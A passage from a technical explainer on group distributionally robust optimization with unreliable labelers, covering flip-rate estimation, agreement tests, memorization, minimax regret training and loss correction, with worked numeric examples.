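The fair method q-FedAvg weights clients by their loss, so it is the closest of these to group DRO. It did slightly better than ordinary averaging on all three datasets, but the researchers had picked the strength of its weighting to give the best results, and on CIFAR-10 the gain was smaller than the variation between measurements. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 clients had 80% of their labels flipped, FedGA, another fair method, scored 41.2% against 59.0% for ordinary averaging. Robust methods carry the opposite danger, most clearly on the skin images, where adding one lowered the worst accuracy of every fair method in the table.

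### Comparing the loss with the features

FedPCA did best throughout the table because it uses a second measurement, which doesn't depend on the labels. The client sorts its images into clusters by their features, the numbers that the network computes in its middle layers. It then calculates a dispersion score,

$$S_k = \log\frac{\sum_j n_{k,j}\,\lVert\mu_k-\mu_{k,j}\rVert^2}{C-1},$$

where $\mu_{k,j}$ is the center of cluster $j$, $n_{k,j}$ is the number of images in it, $\mu_k$ is the average over all the client's images and $C$ is the number of classes. A high score means that the clusters lie far apart, which usually goes with accurate predictions. Hard inputs should therefore combine a high loss with a low score. If the score is high and the loss is high as well, the labels are suspect.

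The server sorts the clients into three groups by loss and score, and treats the group whose loss is too high for its score as mislabeled. In one version, it drops that group's data. Among the remaining clients, it gives more weight to those with low scores. In the hospital example, this would ideally drop the careless labeler's data and give the expert more weight.

Wu and colleagues tested this approach under favorable conditions. Their rare data were images with added noise, which blurs the clusters, and in the main tests only clients with ordinary images had wrong labels. Other hard inputs could mislead the score, including the ones for which Sagawa and colleagues wanted group DRO. A Waterbirds student that relies on the background would separate land scenes cleanly from water scenes. A supervisor who labeled only waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, all correctly, would then have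 a high loss and a high score, exactly like one who had flipped every label.

In *FedRG*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) also use features to look for mislabeled examples. They point out that examples from rare classes tend to have high losses whether or not their labels are right. Their method learns features without any labels, groups similar examples into clusters, and checks whether each example's label is common in its cluster. This too depends on the classes forming clusters.

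How an example's loss changes during training is another clue. In *Beyond Loss Values* (2026), hard examples with correct labels started with nearly the same losses as mislabeled examples. The hard examples' losses then fell steadily, while the mislabeled examples' losses moved erratically. This difference would not appear if the student never learned the hard examples.

### Random assignment, repeated labels and known answers

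A project that controls how it collects labels can separate the causes more directly, most simply by assigning inputs to supervisors at random. The student's own error is then the same for every supervisor, apart from chance, so differences in loss must come from the labels.

The hospital could keep sending its hardest scans to the expert and assign only a small share at random. Suppose this share is half hard and half routine, and each labeler's flip rate is the same on both. The student is wrong on 11% of these scans, so it disagrees with the expert on 12.6% and with the careless labeler on 26.6%. With 200 of these scans per labeler, the standard error of this 14-point difference is about 4 points, small enough to tell the two labelers apart.

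Economists face the same problem when they compare doctors who treat different patients. According to *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, separating doctors' habits from differences between patients typically requires nearly random assignment or an estimate of how treatment would affect each patient. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, describes a study that shows how much the labeler can matter. Across more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases, radiologists' skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

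Random assignment does not distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones. The comparison also depends on the student, because a student that has already copied a supervisor's systematic errors will disagree less with that supervisor than with an accurate supervisor.

Asking a supervisor to label the same items twice measures how random their mistakes are. If the mistakes are independent and the flip rate is $\eta$, the two answers contradict each other with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. That is about 4% for the expert and 32% for the careless labeler, so a hundred repeated scans would be plenty to tell them apart. But repeated labels can miss consistent mistakes. People may remember their first answer, a language model set to give its most likely answer will normally repeat it, and the labeler with the outdated rule would never give a contradictory answer. Hard inputs can also make a careful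 person inconsistent, so a fair comparison needs repeated items of similar difficulty.

Different supervisors can also label the same items. If their flips are independent, the rate $d_{ij}$ at which supervisors $i$ and $j$ disagree satisfies

$$1-2d_{ij} = (1-2\eta_i)(1-2\eta_j).$$

A and B would disagree on 18.5% of items, A and C on 32%, and B and C on 36%. The only flip rates below one half that fit all three figures are 5% for A, 15% for B and 30% for C, so the project can work out each supervisor's reliability without knowing any correct answers. The calculation gives wrong results if the supervisors share mistakes, for example because they learned from the same faulty manual.

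Items with known answers reveal both random and systematic mistakes. The expert would get about 1 in 50 of them wrong and the careless labeler about 10 in 50. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb for how many to use: the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or 50 for a worker who provides 2,500. Researchers derived the rule for tasks such as estimating prices, so it's only a rough guide elsewhere.

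Workers must not be able to recognize these items. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes how workers can jointly identify a small set of them in a large batch and answer them more carefully. The items should also be as hard as the rest of the work. That requirement is a serious limitation when the student is more capable than its supervisors, because nobody may know the answers to the inputs that matter most.

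Projects can combine known-answer items with repeated items. In the rating study for *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022), researchers put five videos with known scores in the first half of each session and repeated five videos in the second half. A project could also repeat the known-answer items themselves. If a rater gives the same wrong answer both times, the error is probably systematic.

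### The agreement test

In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) identify good labelers from their agreement on shared items, without assuming that bad labelers make independent mistakes. The method requires that every labeler be either good, meaning wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of items, or bad, meaning wrong on at least $4\varepsilon$, and that more than half be good.

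A good labeler is wrong on at most $\varepsilon$ of the items, and a bad one on at least $4\varepsilon$. Two good labelers disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most $2\varepsilon$ of the items. A good and a bad labeler disagree on at least $4\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 3\varepsilon$, even if the bad one shares all of the good one's mistakes. A cut-off at $2.5\varepsilon$ therefore separates good pairs from mixed pairs. With $\varepsilon=5\%$, good pairs disagree on at most 10% of items and mixed pairs on at least 15%, so the cut-off is 12.5%.

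The algorithm estimates how often randomly chosen pairs of labelers disagree and links two labelers if the estimate is below the cut-off. It then compares any labelers left over with a member of each large linked group, and returns the largest group. With high probability, this group contains all the good labelers and no bad ones. With $n$ labelers and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$, each labeler has to label a number of items roughly proportional to $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{n}{\delta}$.

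The gap between $\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$ is a strong assumption. With $\varepsilon=5\%$, the gap runs from 5% to 20%, and supervisor B's error rate of 15% falls inside it. The dopanim assistants were wrong about a third of the time on average, and four times that rate would exceed 100%.

The majority matters because bad labelers may agree with one another. Suppose that four labelers out of ten are good, with error rates of at most 5%, and the other six all follow the same wrong rule, which fails on 25% of items. The six never disagree, while each of them disagrees with each good labeler on at least 20% of items. The algorithm finds one group of four and one of six, and returns the six. No other method could do better from the labels alone. If the rule were correct, the six would be perfect labelers and the four would be wrong at least 20% of the time, and all the labels would be the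 same as before. (If the six made independent random mistakes instead, they would disagree on 37.5% of items and would not form a group.)

A few known answers can show which labelers are reliable. When some labelers are perfect but may be a minority, Awasthi and colleagues ask an expert about an item on which the labelers are split, then remove everyone who got it wrong. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the labelers is perfect, at most $2/\alpha$ such questions are enough. The four good labelers in the example are not perfect, so one of them could get a question wrong. But when a good labeler disagrees with the six, the good labeler is right at least 5/6 of the time, so a handful of questions would usually show which group to trust.

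## What changes when the model can memorize the labels

The calculations so far assume that the student cannot fit random label flips, which is why C's loss never fell below its noise floor. A large neural network can fit them because it has enough parameters to learn the label of each training example separately. After long training, it gives the wrong answer on exactly the examples that a supervisor mislabeled, and its training loss approaches zero for every supervisor, including C. The noise floor still limits how well the student can predict new labels from C, but group DRO sets its weights by the training loss.

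### Two regimes

Some students are too small to memorize the flips, and others are large enough but the training method prevents it. Regularization adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss, which discourages memorization, and early stopping ends training before the student has memorized the flips. In all these cases the gap in loss between C and A persists, and the weight on C keeps growing.

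If the student does memorize the flips, the gap closes. If the gap starts at 0.2 and halves every 500 rounds, a step size of 0.01 makes C's weight level off at about 4 times A's instead of growing without limit. The weights also matter less over time, because they multiply gradients that shrink toward zero.

Memorization causes errors of its own. In an extreme case, a student answers each new question by copying the label of the most similar training example. If the two questions have the same correct answer, the student is wrong whenever the supervisor flipped that label, which is 16.7% of the time on the pooled data from A, B and C. With enough examples, a student that fits the same data without memorizing would get every answer right.

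For a student that fits every label, the choice between group DRO and pooled training may hardly matter. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that the two methods produce nearly the same student for linear models with more parameters than examples and for very wide neural networks. Linear regression, which *Contextures* (2025) covers, shows why. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. Only one set of parameters both fits every label and differs from the starting point by such a sum, so training that fits every label ends there, whatever path the weights make it take.

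A team that knew C was unreliable could not solve the problem by giving C a tiny weight and training to convergence, because the student would still fit C's labels. The team would have to drop those labels, which would change the solution, or stop the student from fitting them.

### Why group DRO needs regularization

Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem with correct labels. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the student has to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are a misleading clue. They restrained the students with a penalty 10,000 times the usual size on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, and with early stopping on MultiNLI. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test examples.

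| Dataset | Pooled, to convergence | Group DRO, to convergence | Pooled, restrained | Group DRO, restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

At convergence, pooled training and group DRO both fitted at least 99% of the training labels in every group, and group DRO had a clear advantage only on Waterbirds. A restrained student can't fit every label, so its loss stays higher on some group, and the group weights determine which one. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% with pooled training and 97.5% with group DRO.

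The same restraint makes group DRO sensitive to label noise, because a restrained student is least able to fit randomly flipped labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model of weak-to-strong training with enough data, a student that stops at the right time fits every training example with a correct label and none with a flipped one. If that happened with A, B and C, the remaining differences between their losses would come entirely from noise, and group DRO would concentrate any further training on C.

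Learning from weak supervisors often benefits from regularization, so giving it up to avoid this problem would usually be a mistake. *From Linear to Nonlinear* cites earlier experiments on ChatGPT reward modeling in which early stopping could improve the student and training for too long could make it worse. Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, in linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, regularizing the student can make up for too little regularization in the supervisor.

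Sagawa and colleagues also had to decide when to stop training, and they used the accuracy of the worst group in a validation set. This is sensible when the validation labels are correct. If A, B and C label that set too, the worst group will normally be C's. C's noise then makes it harder to tell good students from bad ones, and any systematic mistakes C makes will influence when training stops.

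### The adjustment for small groups

Restrained students still do worse on new examples than on training examples, especially in small groups. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term that depends on the number of examples $n_k$ in the group:

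$$\min_\theta \max_k \left\{ L_k(\theta) + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_k}} \right\}.$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The new term doesn't depend on the student, so it affects only which group the adversary chooses. With $c=2$, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the best adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. Setting $c$ to 4 on Waterbirds favored the small groups so much that the large ones did worse.

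When the groups are supervisors, the adjustment favors those who supplied the fewest labels. At $c=2$ it adds 0.20 to the loss of a supervisor with 100 labels and 0.02 to that of a supervisor with 10,000. This difference is about the same as that between the noise floors of B and C, so having 100 labels rather than 10,000 counts roughly as much as having a flip rate of 30% rather than 15%.

The adjustment can help or hurt. Suppose C supplied 10,000 labels and A only 50. For the student that fits C best, the adjusted losses are 0.63 for C and 0.68 for A, so the adversary moves some weight to A, which happens to be the better supervisor. If C had supplied the 50 labels instead, the adjustment would add 0.28 to C's loss, which was already the highest. The student would then learn mainly from C's 50 labels, of which about 15 are wrong.

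A more accurate adjustment would not avoid the problem. A student that has memorized C's training labels has almost no loss on them, but its expected log loss on new labels from C is at least 0.611. An adjustment that predicts the loss on new labels more accurately therefore puts more of the noise floor back into the objective.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, instead use group size to limit how much each group's inputs may change. They train for the worst small change within that limit, which is larger for smaller groups, again in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_k}$. The labels stay fixed, so the method guards against unrepresentative inputs in a small group but not against wrong labels.

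### The same noise in every group

Label noise can also make group DRO look better than ordinary training. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) argue that noise with the same flip rate in every group makes a student that memorizes more likely to rely on shortcuts.

Suppose that a shortcut gives the correct label for a fraction $\gamma$ of the training examples. A student that has learned the correct rule only has to memorize the flipped labels, a fraction $\eta$ of the data. A student that relies on the shortcut has to memorize a fraction $1-\gamma+(2\gamma-1)\eta$. The correct rule therefore saves the student from memorizing a fraction

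$$(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

of the data. In Waterbirds, the background is misleading in 240 of the 4,795 training images. Learning to recognize the birds saves 240 exceptions if the labels are clean, but only about 120 if 25% are flipped. If the shortcut is also easier to learn, as it often is, the smaller saving may not be enough to make up for it.

Qiao and Low tested several methods on Colored MNIST, which adds colors to the digit task that Piratla and colleagues used. A digit's color matches its label 90% of the time in one training group and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. They trained small networks from scratch for 5,000 steps without early stopping. Their ordinary training sampled the two groups equally.

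| Flip rate | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, group DRO | Flipped labels memorized, ordinary training | Flipped labels memorized, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 97.3% | – | – |
| 10% | 77.8% | 84.5% | 31.7% | 15.7% |
| 15% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 53.7% | 26.2% |
| 25% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 74.5% | 54.5% |

Group DRO did better at every noise level and memorized fewer of the flipped labels. At 25% noise, however, it was still slightly worse than guessing. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that work equally well in both groups, reached 73.2% at that noise level. When Qiao and Low extended training to 20,000 steps at 25% noise, group DRO memorized the flipped labels too. They suggest that concentrating on the worst group temporarily slows memorization, but nothing in the objective penalizes it.

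The advantage mostly disappeared on real images. With a pretrained network, early stopping and 10% noise, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 61.9% with group DRO and 61.4% with ordinary training, and on CelebA the figures were 63.0% and 63.1%. (The paper's appendix gives 59.3% for group DRO on CelebA, apparently because one of the two tables has its rows in the wrong order.) On Waterbirds, both methods memorized about a third of the flipped labels.

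Ordinary training again drew equally from every group, which makes a large difference on these datasets. With clean Waterbirds labels and careful tuning, Sagawa and colleagues got 63.7% from pooled training, 88.0% from equal sampling and 91.4% from group DRO. The results on real images therefore show that adjusting the weights by loss added little to equal weights when every group was noisy, but they don't show that group DRO is no better than pooled training.

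### Why noise in one group is a different test

If every group has the same flip rate, noise shrinks the differences between the groups' disagreement rates but keeps their order. Suppose the student is wrong on 20% of a rare group and 2% of a common one. With 10% noise in both groups, it disagrees with 26% and 11.6% of the labels, so the adversary still picks the rare group. If instead the rare group has clean labels and the common one has 25% noise, the rates are 20% and 26%, so the adversary wrongly picks the common group.

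So Qiao and Low's results are compatible with the experiments in which noise in a single group drew the weight to that group. Training over groups of supervisors is closer to those experiments than to Qiao and Low's setting, since supervisors' flip rates usually differ.

The two kinds of noise can also have very different effects on other methods. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a method that corrects labels by comparing each image with similar ones. Its worst-group accuracy was 68.9% when 30% of all Waterbirds labels were flipped. The accuracy was 7.5% when 60% were flipped in the two rare groups and none elsewhere, although this made only about 3% of the training labels wrong.

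Uniform noise can also become uneven across groups when the groups depend on the label, as they do in Waterbirds. Forming those groups from noisy labels would put some images in the wrong group. At a flip rate of 10%, about 350 landbirds on land would join the group for waterbirds on land, where only about 50 correctly labeled waterbirds would remain. Nearly nine out of ten labels in that group would be wrong. Supervisor groups don't have this problem, because a wrong label doesn't change who gave it.

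### Pretrained and fine-tuned models

Much of the older evidence comes from linear models and networks trained from scratch, but most projects now start from a pretrained model, which random flips generally harm less. In *Pre-train to Gain* (2025), pretraining on unlabeled images improved accuracy under label noise, and the benefit grew with the flip rate. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares a fine-tuned language model with a simple classifier based on word counts. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered the language model's accuracy by 3.4 points and the simple classifier's by 6.9. When the wrong labels followed the most common confusions between topics, the drops were 7.4 and 10.1 points. The language model's figures come from single runs, but the comparison suggests that pretraining helps less when the mistakes have a pattern.

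These are average accuracies from ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy under group DRO is another matter, as Jo and colleagues found when they fine-tuned pretrained image and text models with uniform label noise:

| Flip rate | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (online comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 66.9% | 57.6% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 59.5% | 57.2% |
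| 30% | 52.2% | 54.8% | 50.1% |

The noisy labels still contained plenty of information. Jo and colleagues' own method gives more weight to training examples that resemble a small set of correctly labeled ones, and at 30% noise it reached 85.3%, 78.2% and 63.1%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a well-labeled set, and reports only a slight drop in worst-group accuracy when up to 40% of the other labels were wrong. Jo and colleagues did not test pooled training with noisy labels, so their results cannot show how much of the drop came from group DRO's weights. They also did not test group DRO with noise in only some groups, which would be closer to the case of unreliable supervisors.

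Pretraining also affects which of the two regimes applies. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so have less opportunity to memorize. Less memorization helps pooled training, but under group DRO it leaves the flipped labels unfitted and keeps the noisy supervisor's loss high. The simulations with linear classifiers may therefore be a better guide to a briefly fine-tuned model than the results for networks trained to convergence. Longer fine-tuning can reverse this. *LiLAW* (2025) warns that fine-tuning all of a pretrained model's parameters can overfit severely to noise, and finds that how a project uses the pretrained model makes a large difference.

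Group DRO can also harm language models when nobody has added label noise. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models to classify what patients and clinicians were doing in messages to each other, such as giving information or sharing a decision. On the three smaller models, group DRO lowered the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, by an average of 1.9 points for the main categories and 1.6 for the subcategories. Some of the labels are probably unreliable, because trained annotators often disagreed (their chance-corrected agreement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect). But the categories also range from 26 to 930 annotations, so rare categories could just as easily have caused the harm.

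## Removing each supervisor's noise from its loss

Supervisor C dominates group DRO because no student can bring the log loss on C's labels below 0.611. Subtracting 0.611 from C's loss, and the matching floor from every other supervisor's loss, leaves only the part that training can reduce. That remainder is the student's regret on the supervisor, also known as excess risk. Minimax regret training looks for the student whose largest regret is as small as possible:

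$$\min_\theta \max_k \big[L_k(\theta)-L_k^*\big],\qquad L_k^*=\min_{\theta'}L_k(\theta').$$

The floor $L_k^*$ is the lowest loss that a student of the same type could reach by fitting only supervisor $k$. Subtracting it therefore also helps with the consistent expert whose complicated rule a linear student can't represent.

Subtracting each supervisor's noise floor from its loss would not improve pooled training. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) points out that the subtraction only shifts the average loss by a constant. In worst-group training, it changes which group is the worst.

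### The algorithm

Minimax regret training is a small change to group DRO. It first trains a separate student on each supervisor's labels and records the student's loss as that supervisor's floor. It then runs group DRO as before, but multiplies each weight by exp(s × regret) instead of exp(s × loss).

The floors are constants, so they don't appear in the student's gradient. They affect the student only through the weights.

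Agarwal and Zhang show the difference with two sources of numbers. One always gives 0.1, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The student must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate for both sources, and its loss on each number is the squared difference between the estimate and that number.

| Estimate | Loss, constant source | Loss, random source | Regret, constant source | Regret, random source |
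|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Group DRO chooses 0.6 because the largest loss there is 0.26, compared with 0.29 at 0.3. Choosing 0.6 instead of 0.3 lowers the loss on the random source by 0.03 but raises it on the constant source by 0.21. Minimax regret chooses 0.3, where the worst regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 at 0.6. If the student could choose any number, group DRO would pick 0.5, the average of the random source alone. Minimax regret would still pick 0.3, halfway between the two sources' averages.

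Agarwal and Zhang's own algorithm takes a lot of computation, because each round trains a new student to the best fit under the current weights and their guarantee requires a number of rounds proportional to the square of the number of examples. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, update the student in small steps instead of retraining it each round. They train one extra model per group alongside the shared student. In each round they draw one example from every group and estimate the group's regret as the shared student's loss on that example minus the group model's loss. The estimates are too low while the group models are still poor, but this bias shrinks fast enough that the largest regret approaches its best value at nearly the same rate as the largest loss does in group DRO.

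For a fixed dataset, *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimates all the floors first and then solves the remaining problem. With $m$ groups of $n$ examples on average, the computing time needed to get within $\tau$ of the best value grows roughly as $m\sqrt{n\ln m}/\tau$, compared with $(m\ln m)/\tau^2$ for sampling one example per group at a time. Ignoring constants, with ten supervisors and 10,000 labels each, this method takes less computing time when $\tau$ is below about 0.015. The guarantees for both of these faster methods cover only convex losses, so they don't apply to neural networks.

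### When the raw loss gives a better choice

Minimax regret isn't always preferable. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three possible students and two groups. In the table, 0.51 stands for a loss they describe as slightly above 0.5.

| Student | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
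| Third | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Group DRO selects the third student, while minimax regret selects the second, which does better than the third by 0.01 on group 1 but worse by 0.5 on group 2. Agarwal and Zhang consider the third student "arguably the right choice".

The trouble comes from group 1's floor, which is zero because the first student fits that group perfectly, even though that student is useless on group 2. Agarwal and Zhang expect such cases when the best students for different groups differ greatly, possibly because of overfitting. The same could happen with supervisors if one of them follows a peculiar rule that a student can learn exactly. That supervisor's floor would be zero, and every student that gives the correct answers instead would have a high regret.

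### Squared loss

How well the subtraction works depends on the loss function, and squared loss is the most favorable case. For the essay graders, the floor is exactly the variance $v_k$ if the student can represent supervisor $k$'s average grades $m_k(x)$. The regret is then

$$L_k(f)-L_k^*=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-m_k(x))^2\big].$$

Mo and colleagues derive the same cancellation for linear students, including those that can't represent the averages exactly. The regret on supervisor $k$ is zero at the best student for $k$. Unless all the supervisors agree, the largest regret at that student is on a different supervisor, so no supervisor can determine the solution just by being noisy.

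When the noisier of the two teachers was 8 points too generous, so was the group DRO student. Minimax regret produces a student that is only 4 points too generous, however noisy the two teachers are. (With more supervisors, the solution is the center of the smallest ball that contains all their best students, if they grade similar essays.)

When labels can only be 0 or 1, the cancellation is less complete, because random flips change the average label as well as the variance. If the correct label is 1, A's average label is 0.95 and C's is 0.70. Minimax regret with squared loss predicts 0.825, halfway between them, while group DRO predicts 0.70. Adding D, the coin-flipping supervisor, lowers the minimax regret prediction to 0.725.

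### The share of wrong answers

Now let the loss be the share of labels that the student fails to match, often called 0–1 loss. Subtracting the floor $\eta_k$ from the disagreement rate $\eta_k+(1-2\eta_k)e$, where $e$ is the student's true error rate, leaves a regret of

$$(1-2\eta_k)\,e,$$

which is $0.9e$ for A, $0.7e$ for B and $0.4e$ for C. The worst case is now A, the cleanest supervisor.

Networks aren't normally trained directly on 0–1 loss, because it gives no useful gradient, but the loss still matters when a project uses validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. If A, B and C label the validation set, the group with the highest regret will normally be A's, not C's, and A's labels are the best guide to the student's real mistakes.

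The hospital's three labelers show where the subtraction helps and where it backfires.

| Labeler | Disagreement now | Lowest possible disagreement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, hard scans | 21.2% | 2% | 19.2% |
| Careless labeler, routine scans | 21.2% | 20% | 1.2% |
| Labeler with the outdated rule | 21.2% | 0% | 21.2% |

Unlike the raw losses, the regrets distinguish the expert from the careless labeler. But the labeler with the outdated rule now has the highest regret, so the adversary would give that labeler the most weight.

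Regret also understates the student's mistakes on inputs labeled by noisy supervisors. Suppose C received harder inputs than A, and the student is wrong on 20% of C's inputs and 9% of A's. The regrets are 8.0% for C and 8.1% for A, so the adversary picks A, although the student's error rate is more than twice as high on C's inputs.

### Log loss

Under log loss, the regret measures how far the student's confidence is from the supervisor's reliability. For a student that gives the correct label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ on every input, the regret on supervisor $k$ is

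$$\eta_k\ln\frac{\eta_k}{\varepsilon}+(1-\eta_k)\ln\frac{1-\eta_k}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

It is zero only when $\varepsilon$ equals the flip rate $\eta_k$, which is 0.05 for A and 0.30 for C, so one student cannot match both.

The largest regret is smallest where A's and C's regrets are equal. There, the gap between their losses equals the gap between their floors:

$$0.25\,\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}=0.611-0.199=0.412.$$

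This gives $\varepsilon\approx0.16$. If a student fits a weighted mixture of the supervisors, its $\varepsilon$ is the weighted average of their flip rates, so the weights must be about 0.56 on A and 0.44 on C. B gets no weight because its regret at this $\varepsilon$ is below 0.001.

| | Pooled training | Group DRO | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability for the correct label | 83% | 70% | 84% |
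| Regret on A | 0.064 | 0.201 | 0.060 |
| Regret on B | 0.001 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| Regret on C | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Log loss on correct labels | 0.182 | 0.357 | 0.176 |

Minimax regret undoes nearly all the damage from group DRO, but it barely improves on pooled training. The two perform similarly only because A, B and C supplied equal shares of the data. If C had supplied 90% of the labels and A and B 5% each, pooled training would give the correct label a probability of 72%, while minimax regret would still give it 84%.

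Adding the coin-flipping supervisor D still lowers the student's probability for the correct label to 75%, with about 44% of the weight on D. This is much better than group DRO, which would select a student that had learned nothing. But the result is the same if D is one labeler among a thousand, provided the other flip rates lie between A's and D's, whereas one such labeler would barely affect pooled training.

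### Correcting the loss with known flip rates

A and C train the student toward different predictions because it must forecast both supervisors' labels with a single prediction. If the flip rates are known, for example from items with known answers, changing the loss can remove this conflict. In 2017, Patrini and colleagues described two general ways to do this, which they called backward and forward correction.

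Backward correction changes the loss after the student has made its prediction. Let $\ell(y)$ be the student's loss if the label is $y$, and let $\bar y$ be the other label. The corrected loss for supervisor $k$ is

$$\tilde\ell_k(y)=\frac{(1-\eta_k)\,\ell(y)-\eta_k\,\ell(\bar y)}{1-2\eta_k}.$$

Suppose that the correct label is $t$. The supervisor gives $t$ with probability $1-\eta_k$ and $\bar t$ with probability $\eta_k$. In the expected corrected loss, the terms with $\ell(\bar t)$ cancel, which leaves

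$$\frac{(1-\eta_k)^2-\eta_k^2}{1-2\eta_k}\,\ell(t)=\ell(t).$$

The corrected loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the student's loss on the correct label. Group DRO can use it without subtracting a floor, and will then concentrate on inputs that are hard for the student, as in the Waterbirds experiments.

The corrected loss has a higher variance. Under 0–1 loss, each label from C counts as −0.75 if the student matches it and 1.75 if it doesn't. For a perfect student, these values average zero over many labels, but their variance is $\eta_k(1-\eta_k)/(1-2\eta_k)^2$, which is 0.06 for A and 1.31 for C. C therefore needs about 22 times as many labels as A for an equally precise estimate. With 1,000 labels from each supervisor, the standard errors are 0.8 percentage points for A, 1.6 for B and 3.6 for C. The adversary picks the highest estimate, so whenever chance pushes C's estimate well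 above zero, C is likely to get the weight again.

With log loss, the corrected loss also has no lower limit, because the term $-\eta_k\,\ell(\bar y)$ falls without bound as the student becomes certain of the supervisor's label. A network that can memorize labels could keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain of every label, including the flipped ones.

Forward correction changes the prediction before computing the loss. It uses an error matrix for each supervisor, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the supervisor gives label $j$ when the correct label is $i$. For random flips,

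$$T_k=\begin{pmatrix}1-\eta_k&\eta_k\\ \eta_k&1-\eta_k\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the student assigns a label probability $p$, the matrix converts $p$ into a forecast probability that supervisor $k$ will give that label, $(1-\eta_k)p+\eta_k(1-p)$. Training then applies log loss to this forecast. The student's single estimate of the correct answer can therefore produce a different forecast for each supervisor.

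Suppose the student is certain of every correct answer. Its forecasts give the correct label a probability of 95% for A, 85% for B and 70% for C, and its losses of 0.199, 0.423 and 0.611 equal the noise floors. Subtracting the floors gives the true labeling function zero regret for every supervisor, so the student no longer has to compromise. This also holds when the flip rate depends on the correct label, as with the content moderator who misses more abusive posts than they wrongly flag, as long as the matrix contains the right rates.

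The subtraction is still worth doing. Without it, group DRO would put all its weight on C, whose loss is the highest even for a perfect student. With the forward loss, the student that best fits C is still correct and fully confident, so the only harm is that training needs many more labels. D is worse because the forecast for D is 50% whatever the student predicts, so D's loss stays at 0.693 and its gradient is zero. Group DRO would put all its weight on a supervisor from whom the student can learn nothing. Subtracting the floor keeps D's regret at zero.

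### When the flip rates are wrong

Estimates of the flip rates are never exact. Suppose that supervisor $k$'s true rate is $\eta$ but the project enters $\hat\eta$ in the error matrix. If the true probability of a label is $p$, a student that fits this supervisor's labels as well as possible will instead learn

$$\hat p=\frac12+\frac{1-2\eta}{1-2\hat\eta}\Big(p-\frac12\Big),$$

or 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range. The student still favors the right label as long as both rates are below one half, but its confidence is wrong.

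If the project enters a noise rate of 20% for C instead of 30%, a student trained on C alone gives the correct label a probability of 83% instead of 100%. Overestimating the noise makes the student overconfident. Suppose experts would split 80 to 20 on an ambiguous input, and the project enters 25% for B instead of 15%. A student trained on B alone would then give the label most experts prefer a probability of 92% instead of 80%.

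Combining supervisors limits the damage, and minimax regret limits it more than group DRO does. When the noise rate is set to 20% for C and to the correct values for A and B, group DRO with the forward loss puts all its weight on C and produces the 83% student. Minimax regret, whose floors come from separate fits to the same forward loss, produces a student that gives the correct label a probability of about 95%.

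Backward correction is more fragile. For 0–1 loss, the estimate of the student's error rate becomes

$$\frac{\eta-\hat\eta+(1-2\eta)\,e}{1-2\hat\eta}.$$

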